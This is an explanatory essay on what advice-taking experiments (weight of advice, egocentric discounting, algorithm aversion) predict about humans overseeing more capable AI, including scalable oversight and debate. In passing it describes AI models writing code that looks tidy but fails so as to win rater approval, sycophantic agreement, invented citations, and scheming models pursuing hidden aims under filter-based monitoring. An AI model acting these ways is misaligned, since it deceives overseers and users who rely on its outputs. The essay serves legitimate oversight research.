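# What advice-taking experiments predict about humans overseeing more capable AI advisors

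## The oversight problem and the advice experiment that resembles it

To study how advice changes people's judgments, psychologists usually ask a participant (the judge) to answer a question, show them the answer of another person (the advisor), and then ask for a final answer. People who supervise AI systems make a similar decision each time they accept or reject an output they could not have produced themselves. The experiments may therefore help predict how well people will supervise AI that knows more than they do.

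An overseer is someone who must approve, reject or rate what an AI produces, such as a programmer who has to approve code from an AI model. Suppose the model solves 95 of every 100 tasks correctly and the programmer, working alone, would solve 70. If the programmer approves everything, they get 95 working programs and five faulty ones, but if they insist on their own solution wherever the two differ, they get only 70 working programs. To do better than 95, they would have to fix more programs than they break, which is hard when the faulty ones look much like the rest. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

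### What depends on the overseer

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists open questions about human supervision of AI during training. An AI model does tasks, people express preferences about the results, and the developer uses those ratings to adjust the model. If raters tend to approve code that looks tidy but fails when it runs, training will push the model towards writing such code. AISI also uses code as an example, because a rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether or how it will run. Errors that many raters share do more damage than random ones, which partly cancel out over many ratings. The agenda lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the causes of shared errors.

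Outside training, the overseer is whoever acts on the output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all from a language model. It also describes developers who release AI-generated code with security holes because nobody checked it, and doctors who follow a wrong AI diagnosis. The paper uses "over-reliance" to mean something people do rather than a feeling of trust, so a programmer who distrusts the model but accepts its faulty code to save time has over-relied on it.

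### The judge-advisor experiment

The psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced the "judge-advisor system" in 1995. According to Treffenstädt's *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), they thought existing research missed the ordinary situation of taking advice, because studies of groups mostly treated the members as equals and studies of individual decisions left other people out. In their set-up, the judge alone was responsible for the decision and the advisors only contributed opinions. The judge and advisors had no other interaction, so the researchers could measure the effect of the advice separately from the other effects of conversation.

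Judges in the 1995 experiment chose from a set of answers with recommendations from several advisors, who stated their confidence and sometimes disagreed. Wesson (2005), in *The Communication and Influence of Confidence and Uncertainty*, describes three versions. In the "independent" version, judges made a tentative choice, saw the recommendations, and then chose again. In the "cued" version, they saw the recommendations before making any choice. In the "dependent" version, they saw the possible answers and the recommendations but not the question, so they had to rely on the advice alone.

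Later experiments mostly used numerical estimates, which show whether a judge's answer changed and by how much. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025), the usual tasks include estimating the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities. A good example is the first study in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), in which thirty undergraduates answered fifteen questions about events of the last 300 years, including the year the Suez Canal first opened. The procedure for that question was as follows.

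1. **First estimate.** The student typed a best guess, say 1905, and a lower and upper limit that should enclose the true date with 95% probability.
2. **Advice.** After all fifteen questions the student learned that there would be a second round. The Suez question came back with the student's own 1905 beside it, together with the estimate of "advisor K", 1830. The computer had drawn that estimate at random from 50 answers that people in an earlier study had given.
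3. **Final estimate.** The student gave a last answer and could use the advice in any way, or not at all.
4. **Payment.** Each final estimate with a better than average accuracy score earned one Israeli shekel, then about $0.30, on top of course credit or a flat fee. The correct answers never appeared.

The main measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge moves:

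weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A student who ends at 1890 has moved 15 years out of a possible 75, which is a weight of 0.2. The weight would be 0 if the student stayed at 1905 and 1 if the student adopted 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the student's first guess was almost four decades too late and the advice almost four decades too early. With a weight of 0.5, the student would have been within two years of the correct date. Judges usually move less than the accuracy of the advice warrants, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

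The formula makes sense only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, as more than 95% of the estimates in Yaniv's study did. When judges choose between fixed options, there is no distance to measure, so researchers count how often the final choice matches the advice. Treffenstädt notes that this count is a coarse measure unless each judge answers many questions.

### The two situations side by side

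The comparison below sets the standard experiment against the case of the programmer and of the raters in AI training.

| | Advice experiment | Oversight of a more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The judge alone | The overseer |
| Who knows more | Usually neither; the advisor is a peer | The AI |
| First judgment | Usually on record before the advice arrives | Not required; the overseer can start from the AI's answer |
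| Form of the advice | A number or a chosen option, mostly without reasons | Text, code or actions, often with reasons |
| Is the truth revealed? | Never in some studies, after each answer in others | Often not before the rating counts; in use, sometimes later |
| Advisor's aim | Often none, because the advice is a recycled estimate | A product of training, which may reward approval |

Oversight and the advice experiment are most alike in their roles, since in both one party supplies an answer and the other decides what to do with it. The person deciding also knows their own reasons better than the advisor's, which is how Yaniv explains why judges hold on to their first opinion.

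The two situations differ in how much the advisor knows compared with the judge. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles from 2006 to 2020, about four-fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the advice comes from one or more anonymous peers, and peers drawn from the same pool know about as much as the judge. AISI, by contrast, assumes that the model has more expertise than its raters. Schultze and Chen devised a task that can include an expert advisor. Judge and advisor each see several imperfect measurements of an unknown quantity, and if both see the same number of measurements, the best weight for the advice is 50%. The experimenter can make the advisor an expert by supplying more measurements, and can tell the judge how many the advisor had. But the judge still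 understands the task and only has less data, unlike a rater who cannot follow the code. Such a rater is perhaps closer to the judges in 1995 who never saw the question.

The programmer may read the AI's solution without having written one first, which makes oversight more like Sniezek and Buckley's cued version than the standard procedure. The evidence on whether this order matters is mixed. When advisors disagreed in the 1995 experiment, judges who had already made a tentative choice went with the most confident advisor in 63.1% of their final decisions, and judges who saw the advice first did so in 70.6%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Wesson ran a version with 86 students, 60 hard two-option questions and a single advisor on each question, and found the reverse. Final choices matched the advice about 72% of the time after a first choice and about 64% without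 one. The two measures differ, because Wesson counted every recommendation and the 1995 figures count only those of the most confident advisor. Still, it isn't safe to assume that making people commit first will make them more independent.

The form of the advice differs more. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, lists five kinds that researchers distinguish: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, neutral information about the options, help with how to decide, and emotional support. Laboratory advice is mostly of the first kind, or a bare number. A language model can mix several kinds in one reply, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe such replies as having citations, assertive phrasing and a confident tone even when the content is false. Models also tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with what the user already believes. A reply can also be partly right. A legal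 brief can contain both a sound argument and an invented case, whereas a date of 1830 is simply 39 years out.

The students in Yaniv's study never learned the right answers, and raters in AI training often don't either. AISI assumes only that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it at the time of the rating. In ordinary use, people sometimes find out whether an output was right, as when a program crashes or someone looks up the citations. But this feedback is late and uneven, and people may never notice a fault that does no visible harm.

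The last point of comparison is the advisor's aims. Treffenstädt observes that in many experiments the advisor is a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier participants, most of whom did not know that anyone would use their answers as advice. Such an advisor has no stake in the outcome and cannot adapt to the judge. Training on human ratings, however, steadily pushes a model to produce what raters approve, which differs from what is correct wherever raters make mistakes. AISI also considers misaligned models that may be scheming, meaning that they pursue hidden aims of their own. People would then have to audit the actions that automatic filters flag as suspicious. The standard experiment has no counterpart to either kind of model, which is one obvious objection to applying its results to AI oversight.

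The settings also differ. Kämmer and colleagues describe participants who decide within minutes, have no past or future relationship with the advisor, and win or lose a little money at most. A programmer may work with the same model every day for months, and a bad decision can harm other people.

### Scalable oversight, consultancy and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people reliably supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well alone. AISI uses the term for the problem itself, which is how to reward the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. It describes the idea behind the methods as reducing a hard question to easier ones that people can judge reliably. For instance, the programmer might not be able to assess a whole program but could check one line that a second AI had flagged as faulty.

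In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and a person decides whether to accept it. This is the oversight set-up most like the single-advisor experiment, except that the AI gives reasons and tries to persuade the person.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. AISI sketches a version with two copies of the same strong model, in which one copy's job is to point out flaws in the other's argument. The hope is that a person who could not have found a flaw will recognise it once the AI points it out. The 1995 laboratory trials with disagreeing advisors roughly resemble debate, although those advisors gave recommendations and confidence ratings and did not respond to one another.

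A simpler arrangement gives the rater an AI assistant. AISI's agenda raises the question of whether people "ignore the assistance" out of overconfidence or "follow it slavishly", which advice researchers have studied for decades. Both are measured against the best possible use of the assistance, given its accuracy. The assistants in this question are weaker than the model being trained, so the rater has to weigh the strong model's output and the weaker assistant's opinion of that output.

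### What the experiments measure

Advice researchers divide the judge's problem into parts, three of which are relevant to the overseer. The most studied is weight, meaning how far people move towards advice and how far they should. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured weight in three studies and asked in a fourth what people would pay for advice.

Another cue is the advisor's confidence. The judge often has little else to go on, but an advisor who sounds certain may not know more. Wesson ran nine experiments on the everyday phrases people use to express certainty or doubt. In its agenda, AISI says that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness partly from tone, confidence and crispness without being experts themselves, and asks whether AI models give comparable signals.

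The third is learning from feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger also studied how advisors gain and lose a reputation with the people they advise. The programmer similarly has to decide how much one crash should count against a model whose last fifty programs ran without trouble, and what they can learn from the programs that nobody tested.

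## How much weight advice deserves and how much it gets

Suppose a judge guesses that a train journey takes 100 minutes, hears 160 from an advisor and settles on 124. The weight of advice is 0.4, which is about what people give in experiments. The right weight depends on how accurate the two people are. The judge should have gone halfway, to 130, if they are equally good at guessing journey times, and most of the way to 160 if the advisor is much better.

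### The best weight

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the weight that leaves the smallest error. They assume that neither person tends to guess too high or too low, and that one person's error on a question gives no clue to the other's. The final estimate is a mixture, (1 − w) × first estimate + w × advice, where w is the weight of advice. Let J be the spread (standard deviation) of the judge's errors and A the spread of the advisor's. The squares, J² and A², are the error variances, and the variance of the final estimate is

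(1 − w)² J² + w² A²

A larger w lets in less of the judge's error and more of the advisor's. The total is smallest when a further small increase in w would add as much as it removes, which happens when (1 − w) J² = w A². Solving for w gives

best weight = J² / (J² + A²)

The judge's own variance is in the numerator, so advice deserves more weight when the judge is less accurate. The formula gives a weight of 0.5 when the two people are equally accurate, so advice researchers usually treat simple averaging as the right policy between peers.

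Now suppose the judge's errors have a spread of 20 and the advisor's a spread of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the advice is 400/500, or 0.8. That weight leaves a spread of about 8.9, so even this weaker judge can improve slightly on the advisor's 10. A weight of 0.48, roughly what people give to advisors who come recommended, leaves a spread of about 11.5, which is much better than the judge's own 20 but worse than copying the advice. At any weight below 0.6, the advisor alone is more accurate than the two combined.

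The table repeats the calculation for a judge with a spread of 20 and increasingly accurate advisors.

| Advisor's spread | Best weight | Final spread at the best weight | Final spread at a weight of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 4.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The last column hardly falls, because a judge who keeps 52% of their own estimate also keeps 52% of its error, and 52% of 20 is 10.4. Even a perfect advisor could not bring the result below that. As the advisor improves, the judge's own estimate comes to add almost nothing. With an advisor whose spread is 2, the best possible mixture is less than 1% more accurate than copying the advisor. The judge could still help by spotting the occasional badly wrong answer, but a fixed weight makes no use of that ability.

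Judges and advisors often make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from the same sources. If r is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the final estimate gains a term, 2w(1 − w)rJA, and the best weight becomes

best weight = (J² − rJA) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

When the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on advice is still 0.5 if their errors are correlated, although averaging then removes less of the error. If the judge's errors have a spread of 20 and the advisor's a spread of 10, a correlation of 0.25 raises the best weight from 0.8 to 0.875, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1, which leaves no weight on the judge's own estimate. At higher correlations, the best estimate lies beyond the advice, on the side away from the judge's first guess. Shared errors are therefore a reason to follow a better advisor more closely, even though the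 final answer is less accurate than it would be with independent errors.

An advisor whose estimates are consistently too high or too low deserves less weight. If the advisor in the example also guesses 10 too high on average, the square of that bias is added to the advisor's variance in the original formula, and the best weight drops to 0.67. Bednarik and Schultze leave bias out of their model and suggest it as an extension.

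Judges rarely know their own spread or the advisor's, so they have to guess how much better or worse the advisor is. Bednarik and Schultze account for this by letting the judge misestimate the ratio of the two variances. In the example, the advisor's variance is a quarter of the judge's. A judge who overrates their own relative accuracy threefold will think it is three-quarters, give the advice a weight of 0.57, and end with a spread of 10.3, again slightly worse than the advisor alone.

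They compared this imperfect weighting with the simpler policies of always averaging the two estimates or always choosing whichever seems better. Averaging did best when the difference in ability was small or hard to detect. Otherwise imperfect weighting usually did best, and it beat choosing in almost every case except when the advisor was far better than the judge realised. Suppose the judge's estimates have a spread of 20 and the advisor's have a spread of 2, but the judge believes the advisor's spread is 10. The judge would then give the advice a weight of 0.8, which leaves a spread of 4.3, whereas copying the advice would leave 2. People who supervise an AI model may well be in this position, since they can know that it is better than they are without knowing by how much.

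### The weight judges give

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 measurements from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 42%. They moved 32% of the way when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

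This description was the only factor that predicted the overall weight when the researchers analyzed several factors together. Paying judges for accuracy predicted weight only when they analyzed it alone. The judge's gender, the individualism of their country's culture and their age made no detectable difference, although hardly any studies included children or people over 65. Whether judges had asked for the advice, and whether it came from one advisor or several, also didn't seem to matter, but few studies varied either.

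Bailey and colleagues also conclude that judges' beliefs about the advisor's accuracy mattered and the actual accuracy did not. The evidence that actual accuracy did not matter is thin. They could code the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the measurements, so they left it out of the joint analysis, and when analyzed on its own it did predict weight. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) include among the field's most robust findings that judges give better advice more weight and that they give advice too little weight overall.

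When the advisor was described neutrally, judges moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as sales forecasts or ratings of doctors. An overseer may face a question with a definite answer, such as whether a program passes a test, or one that is partly a matter of opinion, such as whether a summary is fair.

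The true average is probably lower than 39%. Statistical checks suggested that some studies that found low weights were never published. Researchers also usually record a weight of zero when a judge moves away from the advice, although the formula would give a negative number, which raises the average.

### Choosing the standard

Researchers need a standard for how much weight advice deserves before they can say that people discount it. Bailey and colleagues use 50%, the best weight when judge and advisor are equally accurate, so they describe the 48% given to high-quality advisors as close to rational. They add that egocentric discounting may be less widespread than the literature suggests. But the experimenters had presented these advisors as experts, or their advice as the average of many people's estimates. If those descriptions were true, the best weight was above 50%, as Bailey and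 colleagues acknowledge, and may have been far above it. A judge who gives 48% to an advisor whose errors are spread half as widely as their own is treating a much better advisor as an equal. The 50% standard can therefore make discounting look least serious when it does the most harm. The pooled figures can't show how far 48% fell short of the best weight, because most of the studies gave too little information about the accuracy of the advice.

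Even between peers, 50% only approximates the weight advice deserves. In his first study, Yaniv asked students to date historical events and calculated the weight on advice that would have brought each student closest to the true date. That weight averaged 0.44, while the weight students actually gave averaged 0.27. Participants in a study by Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt had reason to give advice more than half the weight, although it came from people much like themselves. They estimated distances between European capitals and received estimates from an earlier group of participants as advice. The advice was off by 43% on average and their own practice estimates by 64%. The gap arose mainly because a few of them gave wildly wrong answers.

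In Yaniv's study, students lost little accuracy by discounting advice. The advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45. If every student had increased the weight on advice by 0.17, the difference between the actual and the best average weight, the error would have fallen by only another 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Yaniv concludes that most of the benefit comes from considering a second opinion at all, and that the exact weight matters less.

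That conclusion holds for peers, but the formula shows that it fails as the advisor improves. If judge and advisor both have a spread of 20, a weight of 0.27 leaves a spread of 15.6, not much worse than the best possible 14.1. If the advisor's spread is 10, the same weight leaves 14.8, while the best possible is 8.9. Discounting that hardly matters among students would thus add much more error for someone advised by a much more capable AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result for decisions between fixed options, where taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

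### Ignoring, averaging and adopting

How far people move toward the advice varies widely around the 39% average. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or lower, 20% were around one half, and 22% were 0.7 or higher. Soll and Larrick (2009) argued in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* that people often choose between the two estimates instead of combining them. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary of the paper's four experiments, judges kept their own estimate or adopted the advice outright in close to half of all cases, averaged the two in about a fifth, and used some other weight in the rest.

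Soll and Larrick also asked when choosing one estimate is a mistake. Their "PAR" model has three parameters: how much judge and advisor differ in ability, how likely the judge is to detect which of them is better, and how much the two estimates duplicate each other's information. Averaging is usually more accurate, because it cancels some of the error even if the judge doesn't know who is better. Choosing is more accurate when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, and its advantage grows if both people share a bias. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that, for unbiased and independent estimates, choosing the better one becomes more accurate than averaging when one person's error variance is more than three times the other's. In the example with spreads of 20 and 10, the ratio is four, so averaging would leave a spread of 11.2, while copying the advisor would leave 10.

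Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, turned this observation into a two-stage statistical model, which they called the "dual-hurdle" model. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice (a weight of 0), adopt it (a weight of 1) or compromise. In the second stage, a judge who compromises settles on a weight in between. Suppose that judges decline 40% of the time, adopt 15% of the time, and move halfway in the other 45%. The average weight is 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.38, although nobody has moved 38% of the way.

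Separating the stages shows where an effect comes from. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three sets of data and found the three peaks, at zero, at one and in between, in every set. In one set, people had given more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. The whole difference came from the first stage, because people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's answer outright, while those who compromised moved no further towards it than towards other people's advice. In another set, the general preference for one's own estimate came mainly from the second stage. Discounting therefore comes partly from people who compromise but tend to stay nearer to their own number, as well as from those who refuse advice.

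*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, is the largest application of the model so far, with over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. The mix varied widely between people and between studies, and in some studies judges declined the advice more often than they compromised.

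For an overseer, the first stage may matter more. Two date estimates have a midpoint, but two programs or two diagnoses usually don't, so the overseer has to choose one or rework part of it. The share of people who adopt advice outright is then a better guide than the average weight. That share is low in the numerical experiments, but participants in them could always compromise.

### Why judges hold on to their own estimates

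Psychologists' three main explanations for egocentric discounting lead to different predictions about AI. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should give more weight to an AI that explains itself. If they stick to an estimate they have already made, they should discount less when they see the AI's answer first. If they simply think they are better than the advisor, they would need convincing evidence of the AI's track record to give its advice more weight.

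Yaniv favours the first explanation. He predicted that people who know more about a subject would recall more evidence for their own estimate and take less advice. The more accurate half of his students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. But more accurate judges should take less advice anyway, so the result could equally mean that the students had a fair idea of how much they knew.

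Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, tested the idea by letting judges collect more evidence for the other side. The judges estimated the calories in various dishes and, in two of the three experiments, could look at as many other people's estimates as they liked before answering again. They looked at between seven and eleven on average, and the more they looked at, the further they moved toward the advice. Yet they still discounted it, giving it an average weight of between 0.14 and 0.40, when treating every opinion equally would have required more than 0.7. The judges saw only numbers, so the experiments don't show what would happen if advisors gave their reasons.

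The second explanation is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a number one already has in mind. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, compared judges who could form their own opinion with judges who could not. One group estimated the calories in a named food, saw five other people's estimates and then answered again. The "blindfolded" group had only six estimates of an unnamed food to answer from. Judges who knew the food kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time and had an average final error of 76 calories. The blindfolded judges weighted the six estimates nearly equally and had an average error of 66 calories, although they were less confident. Averaging the six estimates would have produced an error of about 55 calories.

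In a second study, nobody had to write down a first estimate, and the group that knew the food was still less accurate, with an error of 76 calories compared with 66 for the group that did not. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had expected that knowing the food might be enough to reduce accuracy, because people form a private estimate even when nobody asks for one and then favour the opinions closest to it. The result counts against the idea that writing down a number is solely responsible for the difference. It does not show which of the other explanations is right, because people who did not know the food had no reasons of their own to recall and no opinion to feel superior about.

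Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity*, also used calorie estimates but reached a different conclusion. Some participants gave a first estimate for every recipe, and others for only some. The researchers predicted the missing estimates from each person's other answers and from the pattern among participants who had answered everything. People who had not stated a first estimate gave the advice more weight, and their final answers did not cluster around their predicted first estimates. Asking for a first estimate, as nearly all advice experiments do, may therefore create some of the discounting that the experiments measure.

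The disagreement may come from the number of advisors, because a judge given six opinions rather than one can pick out those that match a private hunch. The subject may matter too. Himmelstein and Budescu mention earlier experiments by Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in which judges who had given no first estimate pushed their answers away from the advice. They suspect that those judges thought their own knowledge was more useful than people guessing calories think theirs is.

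The third explanation is that people think they are better judges than others. Yaniv doubts this because his students gave more weight to advice when they knew less, which a general belief in one's own superiority would not produce. His argument isn't conclusive, since people can overrate themselves on every subject and still realise that they know less about some subjects than others.

Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested both explanations, this belief and the lack of access to the advisor's reasons. Some participants revised their own estimate after seeing someone else's, and others combined two other people's estimates. All received the same feedback about how accurate the sources had been. Those who combined other people's estimates tended to average them, so people evidently know how to average, but those who revised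 their own often ignored the advice. Soll and Mannes found that neither explanation adequately accounted for this difference.

No single explanation for the discount has prevailed, and several causes may operate together, so nobody can yet say which change to an AI's presentation would remove it. The discount may also disappear without any change on tasks where people have no opinion of their own, since people tend to overrate advice on hard tasks. Some discounting is a sensible precaution when an advisor may be dishonest.

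### Advice far from the first estimate

People also give advice different weight depending on how far it is from what they already think. In Yaniv's second study, the computer picked advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from the student's first answer. The more knowledgeable students gave it weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The less knowledgeable students showed no such decline, and gave even the most distant advice a weight of 0.49.

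The same preference appears when people have several advisors. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 170 students two, four or eight opinions on each historical date. The students' final answers were consistent with dropping the opinions furthest from their own and combining the rest. Dropping outliers can improve accuracy, but only if they are outliers from the group as a whole.

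Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, argue that earlier studies missed the full pattern because they sorted distances or weights into only two or three categories. In six experiments with finer steps, people gave little weight to advice very near their own estimate, more to advice at a moderate distance, and little again to very distant advice. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*, a 2021 study, found the same pattern. People often left their answer unchanged when the advice was very close to it. Distant advice still moved people further in absolute terms, though by a smaller share of the distance.

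These small distances also make the measure unreliable. A judge who first estimates 100, receives advice of 102 and ends at 105 has a weight of 2.5. Researchers often cut such values off at 0 and 1 or discard them, and this choice can change the result. Hütter and Ache found that judges gave distant advice more weight than near advice in all three experiments, but in two of them the effect reversed when the analysis included every trial.

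Under the assumptions of the basic formula, distant advice should get as much weight as close advice. If the judge's errors have a spread of 20 and the advisor's a spread of 10, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the judge's error accounts on average for 80% of the distance between the two estimates, whether that distance is 5 or 50. A large disagreement with a better advisor is then mostly a sign that the judge is wrong. Discounting distant advice makes sense if the advisor is usually accurate but sometimes makes enormous mistakes, as a language model does when it invents a court case. A large disagreement could then mean that the advisor has made one of those mistakes, or only that the judge knows very little.

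Advice can make a judge more confident without changing their answer, but the weight of advice counts this as zero influence. In the 2015 experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that judges became more confident when the advice was close to their own estimate, and the closer it was, the more their confidence rose. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, therefore propose measuring how advice changes the probabilities that people assign to all the possible answers, which captures changes in confidence as well as in the best guess. Changes in confidence matter when an overseer compares their own answer with an AI's, finds that they agree and stops checking. If the overseer and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent advisor would be.

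## When people follow advice too readily

A judge over-weights advice by moving further towards it than its accuracy justifies. When the advice is bad enough, even the usual distance is too far. Suppose the judge's errors have a spread of 20 and a poor advisor's have a spread of 60. The best weight for the advice is then 0.1. Bailey and colleagues found a weight of 0.32 for advisors described as poor, which would give the judge's final estimates a spread of 23.5, worse than the 20 from ignoring the advice. People give better advisors more weight, but the weights differ by less than the advisors' accuracy does, so people tend to under-weight good advice and over-weight bad advice.

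### Advice that judges know is useless

Advice that carries no information should get zero weight, so any movement towards it is over-weighting. In four experiments, researchers told judges that the advice was useless, and the judges still shifted their estimates towards it. The shift remained after the researchers accounted for deliberate use of the advice. They attributed it to anchoring on the advisor's number rather than the judge's own. A warning that an AI's estimate is unreliable may therefore not cancel the estimate's influence on an overseer who has already read it.

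### Hard questions

The best-known claim about over-weighting is that people give advice too much weight on hard questions and too little on easy ones. Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported this in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice*, a 2006 working paper published in 2007. Participants estimated how heavy people were from photographs and saw the estimates of others who were equally well informed. Gino and Moore found the same pattern whether the advice arrived automatically or participants had to ask for it. If a question is equally hard for judge and advisor, difficulty shouldn't affect how much weight the advice gets. For example, when the spread of both their estimates doubles from 20 to 40, the best weight is still 0.5.

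This result is now in doubt. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes how a group of Gino's co-authors set up a project to review their studies with her after concerns arose about her research. On the project's page for the 2007 paper, Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, Moore wrote in November 2024 that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analyzed the data, and that he had never seen the raw data. He added that a replication had failed to confirm the results and that he was unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

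Other evidence supports part of the claim. In a 2021 experiment, participants gave advice more weight on hard questions than on easy ones, by between 0.08 and 0.15 depending on the statistical model. They were also less confident and slower on the hard questions. But the experiment doesn't show that they gave advice too much weight, because a higher weight isn't necessarily too high. Hütter and Ache suggest that people give advice more weight on hard questions because they have less support for their own first answer.

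Whether an overseer should defer more on a hard task depends on whether the task is also hard for the AI. If a program is too hard for the overseer but routine for the model, relying on the model more is correct. If the program is also at the limit of what the model can do, the overseer will feel the same lack of confidence and may defer just as much, although the model is now making more mistakes.

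### Advice that costs money

*Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008) tested whether paying for advice makes people use it more. In the first experiment, 73 students dated events in US history. They answered 15 questions alone, chose whether to see another student's estimate for each, and then answered again. They repeated this with 15 new questions. One set of advice was free and the other cost $4, and about half of the students started with the free set. Students earned 40 cents for each estimate within ten years of the true date. They knew that the advice was drawn at random from other students' answers, so the price did not indicate its quality.

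Gino reported that students gave paid advice significantly more weight than free advice. The difference remained in a second experiment where everyone received advice by default, which addressed the possibility that students who knew less had been readier to buy it. In a further experiment, according to the magazine The Psychologist, students used advice more when it cost more. Gino's explanation was the sunk cost fallacy, in which people try to justify money they have already spent.

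These results need the same caution as those on difficulty. The Many Co-Authors page for the paper, *Living #136*, has no statement about the data, and Gino had no co-author who could supply one. She cites two earlier studies by other researchers in which prepaying an expert increased the use of advice, but in those studies the fee could have suggested that the advice was good. By contrast, participants in a later experiment could submit an adviser's higher score in place of their own, and they did so less often when the adviser was relatively highly paid. So it isn't clear that an expensive AI subscription would make anyone more credulous.

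### Judges with no opinion of their own

A judge who has made no first estimate has no opinion of their own to favour. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie experiments, this helped judges who didn't know the food, because weighting the opinions equally was close to the best strategy. They add that favouring one's own opinion reduces accuracy more when several other opinions are available, because the judge underuses more information.

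If the estimates had shared a large mistake, having no opinion would have harmed the judges, because they had nothing else to compare the estimates with. A programmer who reads the model's solution without having thought about the problem has the same disadvantage. The programmer is right to adopt the solution on the 95 tasks out of 100 that the model gets right, but has no other answer that might help them notice the five it gets wrong.

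### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Most of these experiments used human advisors or numbers that came from humans. Research on whether people treat machines differently began with two findings that seem contradictory.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants saw past forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither, and then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the person. Few researchers have repeated the work. *Replication report resources*, a set of course notes, mentions only one published replication, which repeated a single experiment.

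Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made an estimate, received a number as advice and revised their answer. They gave the number more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

The designs differ in ways that can explain both results. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) showed people the algorithm's errors, and Logg and colleagues (2019) did not. The 2015 participants had to choose one source, whereas those in 2019 could usually combine the advice with their own view. In 2015 the alternative to the algorithm was often the participant's own forecast. The 2019 experiments mainly compared an algorithm with other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. People may therefore prefer an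 algorithm's judgment to a stranger's, prefer their own to both, and turn against the algorithm once they see it fail. An overseer who has just started using an AI model resembles the 2019 participants, and one who has just found an invented citation is closer to those of 2015.

### The same advice with a different label

The most direct test keeps the advice the same and changes only its stated source. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this in 2022 with four tasks that needed no expertise. Participants stated how likely an answer was to be correct, received advice that the researchers attributed either to people or to an AI, and answered again. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid replotted these data in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) and found that beliefs changed in much the same way under both labels, evidence they describe as suggestive.

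Their own experiment had only an AI advisor, and participants discounted its advice much as judges discount advice from people. In it, 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an "AI Assistant" prediction of whether the person was over or under 21, and could revise their probability. If a probability above 50% counts as a judgment that the person was over 21, participants were right 61.8% of the time alone and 66.2% after the advice. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so most people would have done better to copy it. Participants left their probability unchanged in 78.6% of cases, although in many of these the AI's prediction matched their own judgment. Even when they had stated a probability of 10% or less and the AI predicted that the person was over 21, they raised it only to 32% on average.

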